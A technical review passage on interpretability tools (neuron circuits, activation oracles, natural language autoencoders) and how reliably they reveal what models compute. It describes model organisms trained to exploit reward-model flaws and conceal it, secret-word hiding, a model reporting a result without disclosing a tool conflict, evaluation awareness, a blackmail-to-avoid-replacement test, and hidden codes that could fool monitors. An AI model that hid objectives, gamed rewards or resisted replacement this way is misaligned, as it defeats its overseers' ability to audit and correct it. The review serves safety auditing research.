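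Neurons can also form the nodes of a traced computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on all their measures, including interpretability. The two results are compatible because the studies compared neurons with different baselines, and Ameisen and colleagues ignored all neurons below a fixed activation level.

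The strongest doubts concern scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read an explanation that long without another method for finding the important neurons.

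The router in mixture-of-experts models may also account for part of the neatness. If the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons will look specialised. In two of these models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This explanation may not apply to Tigges and colleagues' model, which was not one of the two and whose router depends much less on token identity.

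Another objection is that neurons may look simple only on the texts researchers examine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers wanted to understand model internals partly to anticipate problems in new situations. A description that fits ordinary text might fail in those situations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested using neurons for safety tasks. Neurons they selected without labelled examples steered open models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

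## Can another model put activations into words?

Researchers can train a language model to describe another model's activations in English, and these descriptions have sometimes revealed information that the other model was trained to hide. They are easier to use than neurons or transcoder features, which somebody has to label and group. But a large neural network writes the descriptions, so nobody can see which part of an activation, if any, led to a particular sentence.

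### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in ordinary language. They fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and correct answers, much as developers teach models to answer questions about images.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of questions. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Its prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question in English. For three activations from layer 18, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation h at each placeholder to

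h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the activation under study and ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). Rescaled to length 5, v becomes (0, 5), so the oracle continues with (3, 9). From then on it processes the placeholder like any other token.

The rescaling lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes, but it discards the length of v. In the earlier example of two features on one axis, an oracle would receive the same input for positions 1 and 2, although feature B is present only at 2. Rescaling a real activation loses less information because it preserves the relative sizes of the entries.

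The training set had about a million examples. Some came from the LatentQA data, in which a model is given instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about them using activations from the conversation. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven labelled datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, which needs no labelling because the answers are already in the text. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one GPU.

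Researchers can check the answers to all of these questions against a text or a label. But nobody has a large collection of activations labelled with a model's undisclosed goals, so an oracle can't train on the questions that safety researchers most want to ask and has to generalise to them instead.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 model organisms that give hints about a secret word but never say it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle was trained on activations only from the original model, before the training that added the secret. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. Getting the model to continue a user message that begins "The secret is" was a stronger baseline, and it needs no access to activations. The oracle matched or beat the best method that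 doesn't use activations on two of three tests.

### Whether the answer comes from the activation

An oracle can give a correct answer without revealing anything new about the model. An activation often contains enough information for the oracle to recover the nearby text and answer from it, as any reader of that text could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and finds that it explains many of the oracles' apparent successes.

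The oracle may also answer from its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. They compared a LatentQA-style reader with an ordinary copy of the same model, given the original text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the copy averaged 68% and the reader 61%. In further experiments, a reader with more knowledge than the model it was reading tended to make up answers from its own knowledge.

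A fairer test uses facts that are in neither the text nor the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and collected activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. They then asked an oracle trained on the original model about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained copy that received the same activations. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. These scores are low, but text inversion can't explain them. The fine-tuned models had also learned the facts unreliably, since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about them.

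Better training questions also help. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA questions ask for details of a prompt that are hard to recover from the activations, which encourages guessing. They instead have a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that text. These questions raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Using activations from several layers, along with other changes, raised it to 0.435. The correct answers now concern what the model is about to think, but only thoughts it goes on to write down.

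Bauer and colleagues also warn that an oracle can look worse than it is. On one test of whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle was right only half the time because it kept answering "No". When they instead compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUROC was 0.83.

### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a way to train a model to put activations into words without known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models, a *verbaliser* that turns an activation into text and a *reconstructor* that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried a good deal of information about it.

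The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser has a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The researchers replace the embedding of one token in this prompt with the activation, scaled to a fixed length. The verbaliser then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into the estimate ĥ.

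Training reduces the reconstruction loss,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations and sampled explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE),

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

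At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore warm-start both models on short summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are guesses, because Claude sees only the text.

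The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor's error gives each one a score. Training makes the better explanations more likely, while a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its original way of writing. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

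The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, this second stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. This worked for information present throughout a passage but diluted anything concentrated at one token, such as a secret word.

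### What reconstruction rewards

The loss rewards an explanation only for helping the reconstructor find the right activation, so the explanation doesn't have to be true or even readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. For instance, if only one activation in a collection came from a text about Korean history, "a speech by a Korean king" would be enough to pick it out, even if the original text contained no speech or king.

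*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can certify what a person will learn from an NLA's explanations. Suppose a verbaliser writes "cat" wherever it should write "dog", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swaps the words back. The reconstructions and the FVE stay the same, but a person who reads the explanations would think of the wrong animal. The same argument works for any consistent relabelling. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which an NLA was warm-started on implausible claims. It ended with nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard NLA, though judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

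The explanations are in readable English because of the warm start and the penalty. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code between the two models by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean. Denamganaï gave the explanations to a reconstructor from a different NLA. This reconstructor did as well as the original for Qwen2.5 7B, but the original did better in some tests for Gemma 3 12B, which suggests that the Gemma pair had developed some conventions of its own.

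A verbaliser could also copy the text that produced the activation instead of describing the activation. NLAs sometimes quote from that text, but the training texts are longer than the explanations, so they can't copy all of it. Many of the details they give about the text are false.

### Whether training makes explanations more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLAs for the three Claude models in five settings where they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores generally rose with the FVE, though some of the gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so most of its accuracy came from the warm start. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the original text would probably score highly on all five tests. The tests can therefore show that an NLA is improving, but not that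 it reveals anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information of that kind by asking Qwen3 8B to work out a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. Qwen did this once from the text and once from an NLA's explanations of a few of Qwen's activations on that text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the request they tried. Qwen apparently picks up such facts because they help to predict the next word, but doesn't use them well when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model has less to gain from the explanations.

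Bazzani and Mossing also tracked their NLAs through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming secret words and detecting inserted concepts, but they got worse at identifying the period of a book and the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that this information contributes little to reconstructing the activation, so material that contributes more displaces it. An explanation can therefore become less helpful as FVE rises, even if every sentence in it is true.

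Performance hardly improved after the early steps on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer or the model would have made the same mistake anyway. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's results on a similar task point to a different explanation. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of this information. The models and set-ups differ, so both explanations could be right.

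If NLA training teaches a general skill of reading activations, a verbaliser should also be a good starting point for training an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that starting from a verbaliser worked better than starting from the unmodified model. However, an oracle first trained to predict the preceding tokens was often about as good and took less compute to train. The main advantage of an NLA over an oracle is that it doesn't need a question. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, whereas an NLA can mention Russian without that cue.

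### Editing an explanation

An NLA's explanations can also be used to change the model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests the model has chosen the rhyme before starting the second line.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

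Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

They then added this difference to the model's activation at the line break,

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

with α setting the strength. When α was at least 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version of the new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

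This edit is a steering vector computed from two versions of a text about a single activation rather than from two sets of prompts, so it is specific to one place in one prompt.

They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, which is closer to Kim's recipe of mapping, editing and mapping back. In Opus 4.6 this did not change the rhyme, possibly because a reconstruction loses part of the activation, whereas adding Δ leaves the rest of it in place. Replacement did work in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

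In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contains the word "mouse", so Δ might simply make the model more likely to say "mouse", whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at the end of that line and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers much more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit did not name a number. However, the model's behaviour in this set-up was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Opus 4.6.

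These edits test only the claims that the researchers changed. The explanation of the couplet also described a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. A successful switch from rabbit to mouse is not evidence for that claim.

### Finding a hidden objective

For a more realistic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a model organism with a hidden objective. This was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Part of its training text described an invented Oxford study of 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the organism to exploit 47 of these mistakes and hide that it was doing so.

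The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the organism. Depending on the version of the test, it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the organism's training data. To succeed, its report had to establish that the organism knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just list odd behaviours. Another model graded the reports, using rules that two of the researchers had adjusted until the grades matched their own on 22 examples.

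Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found an NLA explanation that described this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped the auditor connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but not find significantly more of them.

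Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. In an earlier study, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the organism's own data, including the documents about the invented study. This time the researchers trained both tools on general text only. A sparse autoencoder can reveal a concept only if it has learned a direction for it, and training on general text is unlikely to produce a direction for exploiting a reward model.

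An NLA improved auditors' success rate even when they could search all of the organism's training data. It did not help when they could search only the pretraining text, which is used in the first stage of training. Those auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. They did better than auditors with access to all the data, who mostly searched the later training stages, where they expected the problem to be.

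The NLA succeeded without any training text about the invented study, but both of its models began as copies of the organism, which had learned about the study. The verbaliser could therefore have supplied some of this knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activations, as Li and colleagues found with other readers. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the organism has learned, because the finding is correct either way. It matters much more to someone who wants to know whether the organism's activations represented reward models while it wrote a particular recipe.

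The researchers also had earlier work to guide their choice of layer. They trained the NLA just before the organism's middle layer, where that work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not reward models. An auditor studying an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and could miss the objective completely.

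Reading several layers at once may reduce this problem. Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbaliser the activations from layers 8 to 35 of Qwen3 8B, while the reconstructor had to rebuild only layer 24. This NLA was better than the standard one at detecting concepts inserted at an early layer and at naming some of the secret words. On the other tests, it did about as well or better.

### Describing the difference between two models

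Developers often want to know what fine-tuning changed in a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, run the same prompt through the original and fine-tuned models, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and give the difference to the original model's NLA. In principle, the subtraction cancels whatever the two models have in common, including most of the information about the prompt.

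The NLA had been trained only on whole activations, so the researchers first tested whether it could explain sums and differences of activations, using word analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Across four open models, explanations of the combined vector contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. Often, the explanation of the third word's activation alone did not contain the expected word. In those cases, the explanation of the combined vector still contained it 77% to 82% of the time. For these simple relations, the NLA's explanations change with vector arithmetic much as the linear picture predicts, even though the NLA is highly nonlinear.

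They also checked whether an NLA still works after its model has changed. On most lightly fine-tuned models, it reconstructed activations about as well as before, but on Llama 3.3 70B it did clearly worse on prompts about the behaviour that fine-tuning had added. The original NLA was no longer usable after the much heavier training that turns Qwen2.5 7B into a coding model.

The main test used Taboo models, each with a secret word, and neutral prompts that never mentioned the game. The NLA's descriptions of the differences still named the secret word for most of the models. The clearest signal came from tokens before the user's message. The activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor doesn't need to think of a revealing question. The NLA rarely gave one model's secret word when describing another, except for "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which it mentioned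 for all of them.

Extra reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, improved these results. On seven Taboo models held out of training, the share of explanations containing the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The bonus requires someone to know the right word during training, which brings back the main limitation of supervised readers.

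Most changes that worry developers are broader than a single word, so the researchers also tested three versions of Qwen2.5 7B that had learned to give harmful advice. An AI agent used the output of each method to work out what the training had changed, and a grader scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. The Activation Difference Lens is an existing method that combines the logit lens, steering, and letting the model itself interpret an inserted activation difference.

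| Harmful training | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions to both models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Risky extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA beat an agent that could only question the two models, but did worse on average than both other methods that read activations. Its explanations usually began by describing the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article with financial advice, and mentioned the subject of the harmful training only in passing. The agent reading these explanations took the repeated remarks about format to be the main finding, and its conclusions rarely mentioned that the advice was harmful.

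## How often are those verbal explanations wrong?

Most of the specific claims that researchers have checked in NLA explanations were false or unsupported, although the explanations are usually roughly right about the general subject. Researchers call a fluent claim of this kind a *confabulation*. The published error rates cover only claims about the text the model was reading. No comparable figure exists for claims about what the model was thinking, which matter most to safety researchers.

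### Checking claims against the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model split each explanation into claims and check them. In a typical error, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but also named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

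More training does not reduce these errors. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as Anthropic's NLAs trained, and it seems to rise in smaller open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and had a language model label each claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or neither. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims grew to 78% to 84% by the end of training. The share was 76% to 93% for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Zhang and Turner found the same trend in Qwen2.5 7B, where the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

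These figures are not directly comparable. Each study used a different judge, and Lek and colleagues' figure includes claims that the text neither states nor rules out, some of which could be true. Zhang and Turner also trained on a fifth of the usual number of documents. But in all three studies, most specific claims failed the check.

Explanations can become more informative even as they become less accurate. Lek and colleagues showed a judge only the explanation and asked questions that distinguish two very similar texts, such as whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent one to Alice. Early in training, the explanations became about twice as useful for this task. In one example, the text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the person's real name. The explanation was right that the text gives someone's real name, but the three names it listed were all wrong.

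Zhang and Turner's experiments help explain why so many false claims survive training. They had Claude end every warm-start summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The NLA learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims can survive if they carry information about the activation. An NLA they warm-started on deliberately false summaries still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible.

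Some of that score probably came from the few accurate parts. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to invent everything. The final paragraph of an explanation describes the last token and matters most for reconstruction. An NLA warm-started on final paragraphs alone reached 0.67.

### Picking out the true claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final explanation were more often true if they had also appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens. They therefore advise looking for recurring themes and giving little weight to a detail that appears only once.

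The reconstructor is a much weaker guide to whether a claim is true. Deleting a claim that does not reflect the activation should barely worsen the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. However, the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by changing each one to a false alternative. On Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the score when changed. This is a lower bound, because the test detected only 28% of topics that the activations were known to encode. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto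 masked the content words, which suggests that it depends more on the gist of the text than on particular facts.

### The test for hidden codes

A high reconstruction score could also come from explanations containing a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing, shuffling and translating explanations. These changes lowered the FVE slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting explanations to remove contradictions, or shortening them to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE much more. Those changes also remove information, so the larger drop is not clear evidence of a code.

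The test can detect codes that depend on wording or order. But it would miss a code that consistently gives words the wrong meaning, such as the swap of "cat" and "dog", because translation into French may not disrupt it.

Dingeto found codes of this second kind in a small artificial setting, where every text came from a template, so the correct description was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false statements. Dingeto then substituted a reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's output. In the parts of the explanations that contained codes, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. Denamganaï tried the same kind of substitution on full-sized NLAs and got mixed results, so it is unclear how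 common such codes are outside artificial settings.

### Claims about the model's thoughts

Anyone with the original text can check whether it mentions a Korean king, but there is no similar check for a claim such as "the model suspects a trick". The activation is a list of numbers, and the NLA is the tool that is supposed to interpret them. Asking the model isn't reliable either, because its answer may be mistaken or deceptive.

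Researchers can sometimes confirm part of such a claim by another method. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code-execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this, because features for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for one ending in 92. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The graph doesn't settle whether anything in the model amounted to deception.

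It can also help to construct cases where we know what the model did. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3 8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the runs in which it made up a result without saying so. Some NLA explanations at the invented result used phrases such as "mock license records". In runs without an invented result, about 1% of explanations wrongly indicated one. This is reasonable evidence that activations can be used to distinguish invented results from real ones. However, the scores varied so much between training runs that they didn't use the test to compare NLAs.

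Explanations of why a model acted have a weaker record. An accurate explanation should help predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better at predicting this than the transcript alone.

The error rate for checkable claims is a starting point for estimating how often claims about thoughts are wrong, but the two rates may differ. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the rate for checkable claims as a minimum. This assumption is cautious, but nobody has shown that claims about thoughts are wrong at least as often as checkable ones.

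### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld's objection that an explanation can identify an activation without describing it correctly also applies to claims about what the activation does. In their example, an activation appears on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the explanation mentions these words but adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the mention of apologetic words is enough for the reconstructor to return (0.9, 0.1), a squared error of 0.02. If the explanation instead ended with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, a reconstructor that relies only on the apologetic words would return the same vector, with the same error, so the false explanation would score as well as the true one.

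In practice, the second half of the explanation may also affect the reconstruction. Even then, a false statement will score well if its wording brings the reconstruction close to the target, because the score doesn't depend on whether the statement is true.

An intervention could distinguish between the two explanations. If the activation makes the model soften bad news, strengthening it should make replies gentler, which the claim about social class doesn't predict. The edits that changed a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and a reward for even numbers to a penalty were tests of this kind. Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection, but they think Fraser-Taliante and colleagues go too far in calling the result evidence of a belief about rewards. Steering with the edited explanation may work like adding an instruction to the prompt. The activation could then represent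 the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the experiment would still give the same result.

They also point out that the standard advice, to treat an NLA explanation as a hypothesis and confirm it by other means, is hardest to follow where it matters most. When a model answered in Russian, researchers found faulty training data that explained why, but there may be no comparable evidence of a hidden objective in a production model.

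Šekrst and Geld therefore suggest reporting what identifies an activation separately from the explanation's claims about its role. To test such a claim, an auditor could edit it and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the model's behaviour with the behaviour the claim predicts. This is a sensible minimum, but it works only for claims that predict visible behaviour. A successful edit may also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

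### An indirect test of evaluation awareness

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed in the same direction.

To score a transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses and generated an explanation for each. A grader then checked the explanations for signs that the model thought it was being evaluated. If any explanation showed such signs, they marked the whole transcript as aware. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

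The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The flagging rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, the model never said that it was being tested.

In another comparison, they steered the model with a vector computed from two matched prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness of testing raised the NLA score and steering away lowered it. This is the least surprising of the results, because adding a vector for testing should make the explanations mention testing whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

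Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The score fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

These results show that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial-sounding prompts or of a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. The grader's examples support this objection. For instance, the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, although a model could recognise the format of a well-known coding benchmark without concluding that it was being tested.

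The score also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test, 50 explanations would flag about 40% of transcripts, while ten would flag about 10%. A score of 20% therefore does not mean that the model is 20% confident that it is in a test, or that it believes so a fifth of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is arbitrary and recommend using the score only to compare evaluations or conditions.

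The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading what the model wrote. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but sampling doesn't fully explain the failure, because even explanations for tokens right next to the model's statement that it was being tested did not mention a test.

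Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would be simpler, but the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. Its answers can also differ sharply from what it mentions unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate of unprompted mentions was lower for Opus 4.6, at 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

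That study's model organism allows a more direct check, because its marker of evaluation awareness provides a label for each prompt. Like the linear probes, the Jacobian lens did not predict the marker reliably. Activation oracles, when asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, did not predict it reliably either. The study did not test NLAs, so it is unknown whether they would do better against a known label.

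### Training for truer explanations

The most direct way to reduce false claims is to penalise them. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the text and several possible continuations, and rewarded accurate, specific claims. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. For example, an explanation might say only that the text was probably about an academic event, without naming the university's Korean club. When they added the reward only for the last 50 steps, accuracy improved substantially with little loss of detail, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts inserted by steering. Opus 4.8 ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the method does not directly discourage false claims of this kind, which matter most.

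Lek and colleagues instead changed what counts as a good reconstruction. The usual reward scores a single best guess, which can leave useful information unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation correctly says that it is horizontal. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is either 0 or 4, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the explanation doesn't improve the reward even though it rules out half the possibilities.

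Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and noise has changed it to (0.6, 0.6). This point is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so without an explanation the best estimate lies between them. The word "horizontal" in the explanation rules out (0, 1) and moves the estimate towards (1, 0). The verbaliser receives a higher reward when its explanation reduces such errors across many noise levels.

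The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method on the same models. Defects are problems such as unclear wording, contradictions and repetition. The last two columns give scores out of 100 for how well a judge could use the explanations to answer questions about the text, and to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Model | Method | Claims without support | Defects per explanation | Questions about the text | Model's response |
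|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4 | 69.6 |

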